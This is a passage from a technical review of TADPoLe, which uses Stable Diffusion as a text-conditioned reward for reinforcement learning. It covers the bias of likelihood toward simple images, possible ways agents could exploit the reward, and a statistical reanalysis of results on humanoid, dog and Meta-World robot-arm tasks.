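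The same can happen with images. Suppose one photograph in a thousand shows the same blank wall and the rest show gravel, in $2^{64}$ equally common patterns. The blank wall is then the most probable image, about 18 quadrillion times as probable as any one gravel picture, even though 99.9% of photographs show gravel. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues, 2023) cites a real case in which the most likely image under a model trained on handwritten digits is often an empty background, which never occurs in the training data.

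Samples from an image generator fall in the typical set, but reinforcement learning with likelihood as the reward pushes an agent towards the most likely images, which can look different from those samples. A model can therefore generate excellent images even if its likelihood is a poor reward.

### Searching for high-density images

A common way to generate an image is to remove some noise at each step and then add a little fresh noise. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) did this down to a chosen noise level and then stopped adding fresh noise, which steers the result towards high density. They also derived an exact method for finding the most probable clean image, but they estimate that for 256 by 256 images each step would take roughly 400,000 times as much computation as running the network once. Leaving out the fresh noise is exact only if the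 data are Gaussian, but on CIFAR-10 it still produced images more probable than all 512 ordinary samples drawn from the same noisy image.

Stopping the fresh noise at a high noise level gave blank images, and stopping it at a low level gave blurred ones. Stopping it at a moderate level gave cartoon-like drawings, even though the training sets contained no cartoons.

The table shows the average negative log-likelihood in bits per pixel value for ordinary samples and the most probable set of high-density samples. A lower value means the images are more probable, and values can be negative because a density can exceed 1.

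| Training images | Ordinary samples | High-density samples |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (version trained for image quality) | 4.23 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 | 3.16 | −2.74 |
| Faces, 256 by 256 | 1.01 | −4.01 |
| Churches, 256 by 256 | 0.77 | −1.15 |

For faces, the gap is about 5 bits for each of 196,608 pixel values, so the density is higher by a factor of 2 to the power of almost a million. If an optimiser could reach such images, the optimisation would very strongly favour them.

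These four models work on pixels, but Karczewski and colleagues also saw cartoon-like and blurred images with Stable Diffusion 2.1, the model TADPoLe uses. They saw these images even though they put "A photo of" in front of every prompt. This suggests that adding a prompt doesn't make the most probable images realistic, though the evidence is a set of example pictures without likelihood figures.

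They also blurred 192 real photographs of faces at six strengths. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across the 1,344 original and blurred pictures, the likelihood had a 97% correlation with how small the picture became when saved as a PNG, a format that compresses simple images well. The correlation is probably weaker for ordinary photographs, because six in seven of these pictures were blurred.

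Karczewski and colleagues explain the pattern by how many ways an image can vary locally. Leaves can differ in many small details, so the model spreads its probability over many versions. A clear sky can vary in far fewer ways, so each version gets a higher density.

### Likely images are not ordinary images

A preference for simple images can do harm because a diffusion model's likelihood estimate is a poor guide to how ordinary an image is. Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* because they wanted to generate unusual images and needed a way to recognise them. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the likelihood estimate correlated poorly with two measures of how many similar images each photograph has. Both measures use features from an image classifier, which match human judgments of similarity better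 than pixels do.

Diffusion models provide only an approximate likelihood, which might explain this result, so Sehwag and colleagues also tested DenseFlow, a different kind of generator that computes its likelihood exactly. DenseFlow assigned a much higher likelihood to sketches than to real photographs, with an average negative log-likelihood of 1.2 for sketches and 3.4 for photographs, although ImageNet contains few sketches.

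Both results count against treating a low denoising error as a sign that an image looks natural, which is how Luo and colleagues motivate the reconstruction term. A sketch of a person, or a photograph with the detail removed, can have a lower error than a natural picture.

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025) later reported in *Devil is in the Details* that even among ordinary samples, the denser ones are smoother and less detailed. Extremely low density gives broken images. For a model trained on 512 by 512 ImageNet pictures, the correlation between low density and a large PNG file peaked at 84% when they measured the density of a moderately noisy image, at a noise level that Stable Diffusion's usual schedule reaches near timestep 215. TADPoLe uses heavier noise, so the figure may not carry over exactly.

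*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) found the same ranking of images from simple to complex in a diffusion model and four other kinds of network. Three of those four still produced this ranking after being retrained on only the 10% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest density, so the ranking can't come only from having many simple images in the training set.

Extra information about the image doesn't remove the preference for plain images either. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) describes a model that filled in the missing centre of ImageNet pictures. Its most probable completions had uniform backgrounds and little detail, and they weren't necessarily the best reconstructions. A text prompt constrains an image much less than the visible part of a picture does.

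### What an agent would do with the raw error

The raw error is low on plain areas because a denoiser can average over them. Suppose pixel values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with an image weight of 0.6 and a noise weight of 0.8, close to TADPoLe's range. If neighbouring pixels are unrelated, as in coarse gravel, an ideal denoiser has an average squared error of 0.36 per pixel. If 100 pixels share one unknown shade, as in a patch of sky, the error falls to about 0.01.

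An agent rewarded for low raw error could therefore increase its reward by simplifying the image. A robot with a camera on its head could face a blank wall. A humanoid filmed from outside could fold itself into a compact shape or move out of view. Fine, low-contrast texture adds little to the error at noise levels 400 to 500, so removing large shapes and strong edges would reduce the error more than removing small details.

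With a video model, standing still would also lower the error. If a gravel pixel keeps its value through a window of eight frames, the denoiser has eight noisy copies of it, and the error in the example falls from 0.36 to 0.10. Standing still has no such advantage with an image model, but the agent would still earn the highest reward by holding the pose that is easiest to denoise.

### Policies trained on likelihood

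The best-documented cases come from VIPER, a method by Escontrela and colleagues. They trained a video model (not a diffusion model) on recordings of experts and rewarded an agent for the log-probability of each new frame given the frames before it. The model compressed each frame into a grid of codes and predicted the codes one after another, which makes the likelihood easy to compute.

On simulated robot-arm tasks, the video model at first gave high likelihood to recordings in which nothing moved, and the resulting policies rarely moved or touched anything. Escontrela and colleagues suspect that the high frame rate and the arm's slow start in the demonstrations contributed to this by making neighbouring frames almost identical. They then used only every fourth frame, both to train the model and to compute the reward.

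A version that scored predictions of a frame's features instead of its codes had a similar problem. Agents trained on it often ended up in a stationary pose, which earned a high reward. The researchers also expect that scoring each frame without earlier frames would lead to stationary behaviour on many tasks.

VIPER's main remedy follows from the difference between the peak and the typical set. To match the experts' behaviour, the agent's distribution of videos $q$ should be close to the model's distribution $p$:

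$$\text{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p(x)\right] - H(q).$$

Minimising this means raising both the likelihood and the entropy $H(q)$ of the agent's videos. Escontrela and colleagues approximated the entropy with an exploration bonus. The agent's behaviour collapsed without the bonus, and the agent did better when they weighted the bonus and the likelihood equally.

With these precautions, VIPER worked well on many of its 28 tasks, so likelihood can be a useful reward. But its model was trained on videos of experts doing the right tasks in the right simulator, so most videos to which it assigns high probability show something useful. Stable Diffusion was trained on internet pictures, which include many skies and blank walls. Even for VIPER, Escontrela and colleagues warn that if the training videos are unpredictable, an agent may prefer situations in which the model is least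 uncertain.

### What subtracting the unconditional error removes

TADPoLe's reconstruction term removes most of the reward for simplicity, because a blank sky is easy to denoise with or without the prompt. If the errors with and without the prompt are both below 0.01, their difference is between −0.01 and 0.01, however simple the frame is. On photographs, the same subtraction raised the accuracy of image choice from chance to well above chance.

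A simple frame is thus no longer the best choice but roughly neutral, which can still be better than a failed attempt. If a humanoid in the wrong pose gets a reconstruction term of −0.001 and an empty lawn gets 0, the agent gets a higher term by leaving the picture. Over all noise levels, an ideal log ratio would penalise the empty lawn heavily, because people rarely caption such a picture "a person kneeling". But at levels 400 to 500, the lawn may be so clearly empty that the prompt no longer affects the prediction. Most of the penalty would then come from heavier noise, which TADPoLe doesn't use.

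Real predictions also contain mistakes. Let $\delta_u$ and $\delta_c$ be the average squared distances of the unconditional and conditional predictions from the ideal ones. On average,

$$r^{\text{rec}}_{\text{measured}} = r^{\text{rec}}_{\text{ideal}} + \delta_u - \delta_c.$$

The errors in the conditional and unconditional predictions cancel only if they are equally large, so the agent can increase its reward by finding frames where the unconditional prediction is worse. Those frames may be complicated or unfamiliar rather than simple, because the model usually learns unconditional prediction from only the small share of training examples whose captions are dropped.

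The alignment term creates another problem. Suppose a frame is so plain that the unconditional prediction recovers the noise exactly. Any change that the prompt makes is then a mistake, and the reconstruction term equals minus the alignment term. Writing $a$ for the alignment term, TADPoLe's reward becomes

$$r = \ln(1 + 2000a) - \ln(1 + 200a),$$

which is positive whenever $a$ is above zero and grows with $a$. The reward goes up as the prompt makes the prediction worse, because the alignment term has ten times the weight. At $a = 0.0005$ the reward is 0.60, and at $a = 0.001$ it is 0.92. A frame that fits the prompt, with both terms at $+0.0005$, gets only 0.79.

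So a plain frame could score well if the prompt makes the network start drawing a person on an empty lawn. If the prompt has little effect on the lawn, as Luo and colleagues expect, the reward would be close to zero. Giving the reconstruction term at least as much weight as the alignment term would close this loophole in the formula, but it could lower performance. With both weights at 2,000, Luo and colleagues measured ground-truth returns of 218 for standing and 90 for walking, compared with 262 and 226 for the weights they chose.

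No one has documented a TADPoLe agent that hides from the camera or fills the view with scenery. Luo and colleagues do warn about stationary agents, but they attribute them to the noun in the prompt, not to simple frames being easy to denoise. The test proposed in the section on theory, which scores rendered poses without training, could also score frames of the grass and sky without the humanoid. If the empty scene scores higher than a fallen humanoid, the reward favors leaving the picture for an agent that can't yet stand up.

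## Training agents to hold poses and to walk

An agent keeps changing its behaviour to score higher, unlike a fixed photograph or recording, so a reward needs to be tested by training an agent with it. Luo and colleagues trained two simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used set of physics tasks: a humanoid with 21 controls and a dog with 38. The agents learned several poses for which the simulator has no reward. Training them to walk was less successful, and the results depended much more on the settings.

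### Set-up and baselines

Each agent trained for two million steps. Episodes lasted 300 steps instead of the usual 1,000, so each agent had about 6,700 attempts, all from the same starting position. The environments don't end an episode when the body falls over. Luo and colleagues evaluated the final policy of each run, not the best one from training. For the methods that did well, they report the mean and standard deviation over five runs with different random seeds.

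They compared TADPoLe with four other rewards, all using TD-MPC with the same settings:

- VLM-RM is the CLIP reward from Rocamonde and colleagues, here with a CLIP network about the size of Stable Diffusion 2.1.
- LIV also compares frames with text, using a CLIP-based network fine-tuned on videos of robots.
- Text2Reward asks a language model to write the reward as code, which can read the simulator's speeds and joint positions.
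- ViCLIP-RM, which Luo and colleagues built for the walking tests, rewards the similarity between the prompt and eight video frames, using a video version of CLIP.

The language model behind Text2Reward was GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so its scores reveal little about rewards written by current models.

For standing and walking, Luo and colleagues report the return under the simulator's ground-truth reward. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, which adapts the Control Suite's code, the standing reward depends on more than a straight spine:

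$$r_{\text{stand}} = \frac{4 + c}{5} \cdot h \cdot u \cdot m.$$

All four letters stand for numbers between 0 and 1. The value of $c$ is higher when the agent uses less effort. The term $h$ reaches 1 when the head is at least 1.4 metres up, $u$ when the torso is nearly vertical, and $m$ when the body isn't drifting horizontally. For walking, ManiSkill replaces $m$ with the forward speed in metres per second, capped at 1. Each step earns at most 1 point, so an episode of 300 steps earns at most 300.

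Most poses have no such formula. For these, Luo and colleagues paid 25 people on the survey platform Prolific to watch one video per method and decide whether it matched the prompt. A method passed if more than half of them said yes.

### Holding a pose

With the prompt "a person standing", TADPoLe's agents had an average return of 254 (± 9), VLM-RM's 247 (± 17) and agents trained on the ground-truth reward 288 (± 5). LIV and Text2Reward scored about 11. With only five runs per method, the gap between TADPoLe and VLM-RM is too small to show which is better. Both come close to the ground-truth agents, but TADPoLe had an advantage because Luo and colleagues chose its weights partly by their effect on this task.

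The table shows the percentage of viewers who thought that each video matched its prompt.

| Prompt | TADPoLe | VLM-RM | LIV | Text2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a person in lotus position" | 60 | 52 | 28 | 4 |
| "a person doing splits" | 84 | 64 | 88 | 0 |
| "a person kneeling" | 64 | 48 | 4 | 0 |
| "a dog standing" | 84 | 16 | 0 | 40 |

TADPoLe is the only method that passed on all four prompts. Its results for the splits and the dog are convincing, but those for kneeling and the lotus position are close. If the public were evenly split on the kneeling video, 16 or more of 25 viewers would approve of it 11% of the time. For the lotus position, 15 or more would approve 21% of the time. VLM-RM passed on the lotus position with 13 approvals and failed on kneeling with 12.

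The main weakness is that each percentage describes one video, which a larger panel would not fix. Because behaviour varies between runs, the study doesn't show how often TADPoLe would produce a good kneeling agent. LIV illustrates the problem, since its score on the splits was the highest in the table, one viewer ahead of TADPoLe, but it failed on every other prompt.

VLM-RM's failure at kneeling may also be partly due to the set-up. When Rocamonde and colleagues improved the textures and moved the camera in their own humanoid environment, agents trained with a CLIP reward knelt successfully in every trial. They used a different learning algorithm and a different way of judging success, so the two results don't contradict each other. But their result makes it harder to conclude that a diffusion model is better than CLIP at recognising a kneeling figure.

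Luo and colleagues also showed viewers pairs of videos and asked which looked more natural. They compared their method with VLM-RM for poses and with ViCLIP-RM for walking.

| Behaviour | Preferred TADPoLe or Video-TADPoLe (%) |
|---|---|
| Dog standing | 87.5 |
| Humanoid walking | 84.0 |
| Dog walking | 76.0 |
| Humanoid kneeling | 70.8 |
| Humanoid in lotus position | 62.5 |
| Humanoid doing splits | 62.5 |

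A figure of 62.5% fits 15 answers out of 24, and viewers choosing at random would reach at least that figure 15% of the time. The preferences for the dog and for walking are much clearer. However, viewers may have found a video less natural because the agent in it had failed at its task. Only 16% thought VLM-RM's dog was standing, for example. A better comparison would use two agents that both succeed, one trained with the reconstruction term, the part of the reward meant to encourage natural behaviour, and one trained without it.

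### Hands on hips

The poses are already evidence that the reward depends on more than the noun "person", since a reward based only on that noun would give an agent no reason to kneel rather than stand. Luo and colleagues tested finer distinctions by adding either "with hands above head" or "with hands on hips" to the standing prompt. They judged by inspection that the agents learned to place their hands differently. On their project page, they more cautiously describe a humanoid that "seeks to place their hands on their hips".

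Tests on photographs suggested that large areas of an image can outweigh small ones. These agents are a counterexample, at least for a figure in front of a plain background, because the arms cover only a small part of the frame. The evidence is limited to a few example agents, without viewer ratings or a count of successful runs. Scoring each finished pose under the other agent's prompt would show directly whether the reward distinguishes the two poses.

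Saved policies from the middle of training show how the poses developed. With "hands on hips", the agent had learned to stand by 1.5 million steps but put its hands on its hips only by the end. With "a person kneeling", it first knelt on all fours and later on one knee. This suggests that partly correct poses earned enough reward to guide the agent towards the full pose. Tests that only involve choosing between finished pictures can't establish this. A shorter run would have produced a worse result from the same prompt.

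### Walking

For walking, Luo and colleagues used Video-TADPoLe, which scores several frames together. The table shows ground-truth returns, with standard deviations where they report them.

| Reward used in training | Humanoid, "a person walking" | Dog, "a dog walking" |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 275.1 (± 9.2) | 280.1 (± 3.1) |
| Video-TADPoLe | 145.6 (± 48.2) | 60.2 (± 8.8) |
| ViCLIP-RM | 25.5 (± 40.5) | 14.7 (± 9.8) |
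| Text2Reward | 3.4 | 63.2 |
| LIV | 0.7 | 16.9 |

Video-TADPoLe's humanoid earned 53% of the ground-truth agent's return, and its dog earned 21%. These percentages don't measure how well the agents walk. Under a formula like ManiSkill's, a humanoid that walks upright at half a metre per second for the whole episode would score roughly 150, and so would one that walks at full speed for half the episode and lies on the ground for the rest.

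ManiSkill's walking task also averages the reward with a constant bonus for staying in the episode. Luo and colleagues' environment can't include such a bonus, since LIV's agent scored less than 1 point, but it may partly reward standing upright without moving. If it does, a return of 146 implies even slower or less frequent walking.

Luo and colleagues reply that the comparison is unfavourable to any reward based on images, because the ground-truth reward may require a certain speed and an agent trained from video has no access to the speed sensor or the threshold. This is a fair point, since a slow walk satisfies the prompt "a person walking". But it doesn't explain the large differences between runs. The method also benefited indirectly from some information about the ground-truth reward, since Luo and colleagues used walking returns to choose the weights and reported the best window length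 for each task. Publishing each agent's average speed, distance covered and time spent upright would show how much of the shortfall comes from speed.

The dog's return is harder to defend in this way. Luo and colleagues observe that their dog seems to take steps "rather than remain stationary", which implies that the competing agents, presumably including Text2Reward's, stayed in place. If so, a dog can earn about 60 points without walking. For example, a reward that gave a fifth of the maximum for staying upright would total 60 over 300 steps. The return is therefore not evidence that Video-TADPoLe's dog moved forward. The evidence that it walked comes from viewers, most of whom accepted it as "a dog walking" and rejected Text2Reward's dog.

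However, viewers were not very strict. A majority also accepted ViCLIP-RM's humanoid, which stepped sideways in a lopsided posture and earned less than a tenth of the ground-truth agent's return. Moving sideways doesn't by itself explain the low return, because the Control Suite's humanoid reward permits walking sideways or backwards. The returns also varied widely between runs. Four runs with returns near 5 and one near 107 would give roughly the published mean and standard deviation, so the verdict may depend heavily on which run viewers saw. For the humanoid, the 84% preference for Video-TADPoLe's movement is more informative than both methods passing.

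### Weights and scaling

Luo and colleagues tried five pairs of weights for the alignment term ($w_1$) and the reconstruction term ($w_2$). The table shows the humanoid's ground-truth return for each pair.

| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Standing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2000 | 249.8 | 2.7 |
| 1000 | 2000 | 240.1 | 121.2 |
| 2000 | 200 | 262.2 | 226.3 |
| 2000 | 1000 | 195.9 | 152.3 |
| 2000 | 2000 | 218.2 | 90.2 |

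Every pair of weights taught the humanoid to stand, but the walking returns range from almost nothing to 226. Luo and colleagues conclude that the alignment term is crucial. The worst and best walking results support this, since the agent failed when the reconstruction term had ten times the weight of the alignment term and did best when the ratio was reversed. The pattern between these extremes is irregular. With $w_2$ fixed at 2000, doubling the alignment weight from 1000 to 2000 lowered the return from 121 to 90, but walking returns vary so much between runs that this difference could easily be luck.

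They also compared symlog with other ways of scaling the two terms, averaging over three runs. "Direct" applies the weights alone. Symexp is the inverse of symlog, so it exaggerates large values instead of compressing them. The last two columns show results with the reward rescaled by an estimated range, or by an estimated mean and standard deviation.

| Task | Symlog | Direct | Symexp | Min-max | Standardisation |
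|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid standing | 267.2 | 239.7 | 241.5 | 256.8 | 236.6 |
| Humanoid walking | 226.3 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 61.3 | 134.7 |
| Dog walking | 81.2 | 35.3 | 9.5 | 6.2 | 5.1 |

Standing again worked with every option, but not every option worked for walking. All the alternatives used the weights and noise levels chosen for symlog, so some might have done better with their own settings. Luo and colleagues see the reuse of settings as the main benefit of symlog, and the results support that more limited conclusion.

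The standing result with direct scaling is indirect evidence for Luo and colleagues' hypothesis that the prompt has more effect on a frame that matches it. In the two-pose example from the section on theory, the lying figure had a much larger alignment term, and only symlog's compression kept that term from deciding the ranking. Without symlog and with the same weights, the lying figure would score about 2,140 and the standing one about 300, so an agent trained on such a reward should lie down. The real agent stood up and earned 240. Unless the reconstruction term was many times larger than the alignment term, Stable Diffusion's alignment term can't have favoured the fallen humanoid as strongly as in the example.

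Window length is the other important setting for walking. The dog's result comes from windows of four frames. Luo and colleagues report that windows of eight frames or more consistently lowered performance, but they don't publish the returns for the other lengths they tried, so it is unclear how much a wrong choice hurts performance.

### Why 226 became 146

The humanoid's walking return is 226 in both comparisons of settings but 146 in the main results. If the main results had added two runs to the same three, those two would have to average about 25 to lower the overall average that far, and the standard deviation over all five would be at least 99. The published standard deviation is 48, so at least some of the runs behind the two averages must be different.

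The return for the dog also fell, from 81 to 60, and the return for standing fell from 267 to 254. Selection could explain part of these drops. When researchers try several settings and keep the one with the highest return, that setting tends to have been lucky as well as good, and new runs with it usually do worse. The five-run averages are the better guide to what a user should expect.

Even those runs differ widely. The standard deviation is 33% of the mean for Video-TADPoLe's walking humanoid, but only 3% for TADPoLe's standing humanoid and for a humanoid trained to walk with the ground-truth reward. Luo and colleagues attribute the variation to the new noise that the method draws at every step. Noise probably contributes, but it can't be the whole explanation, because returns also vary when agents are trained with CLIP rewards, which involve no random noise. VLM-RM's standing returns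 had a larger standard deviation than TADPoLe's, and the standard deviation of ViCLIP-RM's walking returns was larger than their mean.

Another possible cause is that several different behaviours earn similar rewards, and chance decides which one the agent finds first. In that case, averaging more noise samples per frame would help little. Training several agents with the noise held fixed but different initial policy weights would show how much variation remains.

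### Agents that stay still

Luo and colleagues warn that an agent may match the noun in a prompt and stay still. With "a dog walking", for instance, a clear view of a dog might already earn most of the available reward. They don't name a prompt for which this happened, and the stationary dogs they describe were trained with other rewards, VLM-RM and ViCLIP-RM. Those dogs took up one pose and held it. VLM-RM's humanoid also stayed upright without moving much.

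Since users can't weight individual words, they can only rewrite the prompt, which changes the whole text encoding at once. A more targeted option would be to replace the unconditional prediction in the reconstruction term with a prediction for the noun alone:

$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(\tilde{o}, t, \text{“a dog”}) - \epsilon \rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_\theta(\tilde{o}, t, \text{“a dog walking”}) - \epsilon \rVert^2.$$

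A frame that only shows a dog would then gain little, because the noun improves both predictions. Rocamonde and colleagues use a similar idea with CLIP, called goal-baseline regularisation, in which a neutral description of the agent helps to remove features unrelated to the task. Their rewards correlated best with the ground truth when they used it. Luo and colleagues didn't test an equivalent for diffusion models, and it would not stop an agent from preferring to hold a single pose that looks very much like walking.

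### Reward and true return during training

As evidence that the reward is sound, Luo and colleagues plot Video-TADPoLe's return beside the ground-truth return during training. The two are positively correlated for both the humanoid and the dog, which rules out a reward that is unrelated to the task or that falls as the agent improves. The final humanoids could still walk after two million steps, so the later collapse of the true reward that Skalse and colleagues describe had not yet happened.

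But two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if they are only loosely linked. A humanoid has to get up before it can walk, so a reward only for being upright would also rise with the walking return. The plot's scale is consistent with a loose link. The humanoid's Video-TADPoLe return stays between roughly 160 and 240 throughout, while the true return starts near zero, so an agent that can't yet walk gets about two thirds of the best agent's reward.

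Comparing finished agents would be a stricter test, because it removes the shared upward trend. If the agent with the highest Video-TADPoLe return also walks best, a user with no ground-truth reward could train several agents and keep the highest-scoring one. Five runs per task are few for this comparison, but enough to reveal a serious mismatch. The simulator has no ground-truth return for kneeling or the splits, so researchers would have to collect viewers' ratings of many agents and check whether the ratings rise with the reward.

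## Training robot arms to complete tasks

A simulator can record whether a robot arm has opened a drawer, whereas viewers have to judge whether a humanoid is kneeling. Luo and colleagues tested TADPoLe on twelve tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. *Meta-World+* (2025), an updated version, describes the original benchmark as 50 tasks for a single simulated Sawyer arm. Each task has its own success test, typically whether an object has come within a small distance of its goal position. *Meta-World* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, explains that reward values do not directly show how successful a policy is.

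In these experiments the success test is also part of the reward. If $s_k$ is 1 when the simulator registers success at step $k$ and 0 otherwise, the agent receives

$$r_k = r^{\text{text}}_k + 2\,s_k.$$

Luo and colleagues took this design from *Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which added a sparse success signal to a reward from a video model trained on recordings of experts. In place of the video model's reward, TADPoLe uses the same image-based reward as it does for poses.

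Each agent trained for 700,000 steps, about a third as many as the humanoids. Luo and colleagues trained ten agents per task with different random seeds and tested the final policies in 30 attempts. They repeated this with agents trained on VLM-RM, the CLIP reward, plus the same success signal. An appendix adds agents trained on the success signal alone, which is the most informative comparison. The table shows success rates in percent.

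| Task | Prompt | Signal alone | TADPoLe + signal | VLM-RM + signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | "opening a door" | 0 | 40.0 | 0 |
| Door Close | "closing a door" | 99.7 | 100 | 79.7 |
| Drawer Open | "opening a drawer" | 74.7 | 45.3 | 10.0 |
| Drawer Close | "closing a drawer" | 99.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Window Open | "opening a window" | 94.3 | 74.0 | 9.7 |
| Window Close | "closing a window" | 93.0 | 30.0 | 0 |
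| Coffee Push | "pushing a white mug towards the coffee machine" | 46.3 | 18.6 | 4.0 |
| Button Press | "pressing a button" | 86.7 | 73.0 | 30.0 |
| Soccer | "pushing a soccer ball into the net" | 12.7 | 25.0 | 5.3 |
| Lever Pull | "pulling a lever" | 0 | 0 | 11.3 |
| Peg Insert Side | "inserting a peg into the slot" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shelf Place | "placing an object on the shelf" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the first ten | | 60.7 | 50.6 | 25.0 |
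| Average of all twelve | | 50.6 | 42.2 | 20.8 |

### The success signal on its own

The paper's main text leaves out the last two tasks, which no method solved, and reports averages of 50.6% for TADPoLe and 25.0% for VLM-RM. The appendix also gives an average of 50.6% for the success signal alone, but that figure covers all twelve tasks, so it doesn't mean that the signal alone and TADPoLe tied. Adding the diffusion reward to the success signal lowered the average by 10 points on the same ten tasks and by 8 points on all twelve.

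Luck with random seeds is unlikely to explain the 10-point gap, since the published standard deviations imply a standard error of less than 4 points. The choice of tasks matters more. Over the nine tasks other than Window Close, the signal alone averages 57.1% and TADPoLe averages 52.9%.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the sparse signal has the higher average, but they emphasise two other results. One is that VLM-RM lowered success far more than TADPoLe did, which makes TADPoLe the better text-based reward. This is well supported, since both methods had the same learning algorithm and success signal, and TADPoLe did better on eight of the ten tasks, equally well on Drawer Close and worse only on Lever Pull. However, the two text rewards may differ in typical size, so a bonus of 2 may have more influence alongside one than alongside the other.

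The other result is on Door Open, which TADPoLe's agents solved 40% of the time and the other agents never solved. The standard deviation of 49.0 points is what would result if four of the ten agents opened the door in every attempt and six never opened it. If the diffusion reward made no difference, four successful agents out of twenty would all fall in the TADPoLe group about 4% of the time. That is encouraging, but less so because Door Open was picked from twelve tasks for having the best result. Lever Pull similarly favours CLIP, since only VLM-RM's agents ever succeeded at it.

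It isn't surprising that the signal alone fails on Door Open, because an agent that moves at random will hardly ever take hold of the handle and pull. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), who propose a reward based on generated videos in *TeViR*, also trained agents on Meta-World's sparse signal alone, with a different algorithm and camera images as input. Their agents made progress on closing the door, which random movements will sometimes knock shut, but had great difficulty opening it.

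### Helping and hindering exploration

An agent trained on the signal alone receives a reward of zero at every step until its first success. Until then, the reward is the same for every position of the arm, so the agent has to succeed by accident. This works better than one might expect, because the arm has only four controls, compared with the humanoid's 21, and several of the tasks need only a push.

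A text-based reward is dense, meaning that it gives the agent a score at every step, so it influences how the arm moves from the start. The agent spends more time in high-scoring positions, which makes it more likely to catch the door handle by chance if those positions are near the handle, and less likely if they are elsewhere.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gets 1,000 attempts during training and that random movement closes a window in one attempt out of 300. The agent then has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. If the text reward draws the arm away from the window and cuts the rate to one in 3,000, that chance drops to 28%. On a harder task, random movement might succeed once in 20,000 attempts, which gives the agent a 5% chance of at least one success. A text reward that raises the rate to one in 2,000 increases that chance to 39%. A tenfold decrease or increase in the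 rate of accidental success would therefore produce results much like those for Window Close and Door Open, respectively.

The spread between seeds fits this account. TADPoLe's standard deviation on Window Close is 45.8 points, which is what ten agents would produce if three always succeeded and seven never did. An agent that happens to succeed early can learn from the success signal, while the others have only the text reward. The drop on Coffee Push is also too large to attribute easily to chance. The drops on Drawer Open, Window Open and Button Press, and the gain on Soccer, are less certain because the agents varied so much.

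*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the gripper's path under a CLIP-style reward and shows how a text reward can steer an arm wrongly. On the window-closing task, the gripper moved close to the window but never touched the handle. On the door-opening task, it moved to roughly where it would be after opening the door and stayed there, but it never touched the handle and the door remained shut. The paper is inconsistent about whether these agents also received the sparse signal. Luo and colleagues do not report where the arm ended up in TADPoLe's failed runs, so their agents may have failed differently.

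Neither text reward led to a single success on Peg Insert Side or Shelf Place. Both tasks require the arm to pick something up and place it precisely, and both prompts describe a relation between objects, which diffusion classifiers often fail to recognise in still images. It is impossible to tell from these failures which difficulty mattered more.

### Lingering near a closed window

The incentive to stall described in the section on theory may explain the result on Window Close, since the words "closing a window" may fit a nearly closed window better than a shut one. No published experiment tests this hypothesis for TADPoLe.

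Whether the success signal can overcome this incentive depends on how often the agent receives it. In the earlier door example, each step scored 0.8 with the door half closed and 0.6 with it closed, so stalling earned 80 points and finishing earned 64. A single bonus of 2 would raise the total for finishing to only 66. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024), which studies agents that learn from cluttered images, uses a sparse version of Meta-World that gives a reward on every step for which the success condition holds. If TADPoLe's agents receive their bonus this way, each step with the door closed is worth 2.6, and finishing earns far more than stalling.

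Even then, an agent could get stuck. Its reward would fall from 0.8 towards 0.6 as it approached the goal, and would jump to 2.6 only once the simulator registered success. An agent that has never succeeded has no data about the jump, so its learned model predicts only the fall. TD-MPC plans at most five actions ahead. Its default settings, which Luo and colleagues kept, reduce the exploration parameter from 0.5 to 0.05 over the first 25,000 steps, less than 4% of the training.

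Such a fall has occurred with related methods. When Huang and colleagues scored recordings of experts, their reward dropped at the final stage of two door-opening tasks, which they attribute to the difficulty of modelling how a door moves. *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a corrected CLIP-style reward, plots several CLIP-style rewards along a successful button press. These rewards often wavered or fell as the arm neared the goal. Chen and colleagues show an agent trained on the similarity between its video and the task description. It approaches the window but fails to close it.

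But TADPoLe's agents closed the door and the drawer in every test, although those prompts have the same form. A single shove may finish these tasks before the agent starts to linger, so these successes don't rule out lingering on Window Close. Alternatively, Stable Diffusion may recognise little in Meta-World's images of windows. The success rate on Window Open also fell, though by 20 points, compared with 63 on Window Close.

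A researcher could tell these explanations apart without training an agent. Meta-World comes with scripted policies that solve its tasks, so the researcher could record one closing the window and, for each frame, average TADPoLe's reward over many noise samples. If lingering is the cause, the reward should peak shortly before the window shuts. A flat or erratic curve would suggest poor recognition. Videos of the seven unsuccessful agents would also help.

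Depending on how researchers count success, the success rate could hide an agent's lingering near the goal. According to *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025), the original Meta-World criterion counts an attempt as successful if the object reaches its goal at any point, while some papers require it to be there at the end. An agent that hovers around the threshold could pass the first test and fail the second. Luo and colleagues do not say which criterion they used.

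### Keeping the guidance without the pull

Zhou and colleagues describe a broader version of the problem, in which irrelevant actions earn small positive scores and agents collect these instead of making progress. They estimate a threshold from the scores in the first 10,000 steps and push anything below it towards zero. This should stop an agent from collecting small scores by idling in a corner, but it wouldn't stop one from lingering at a nearly closed window, where the score is high.

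Paying for changes in the score would address lingering more directly. If $\Phi_k$ is the text score of the frame before an action and $\Phi_{k+1}$ the score of the frame after it, the agent would receive

$$\gamma\,\Phi_{k+1} - \Phi_k$$

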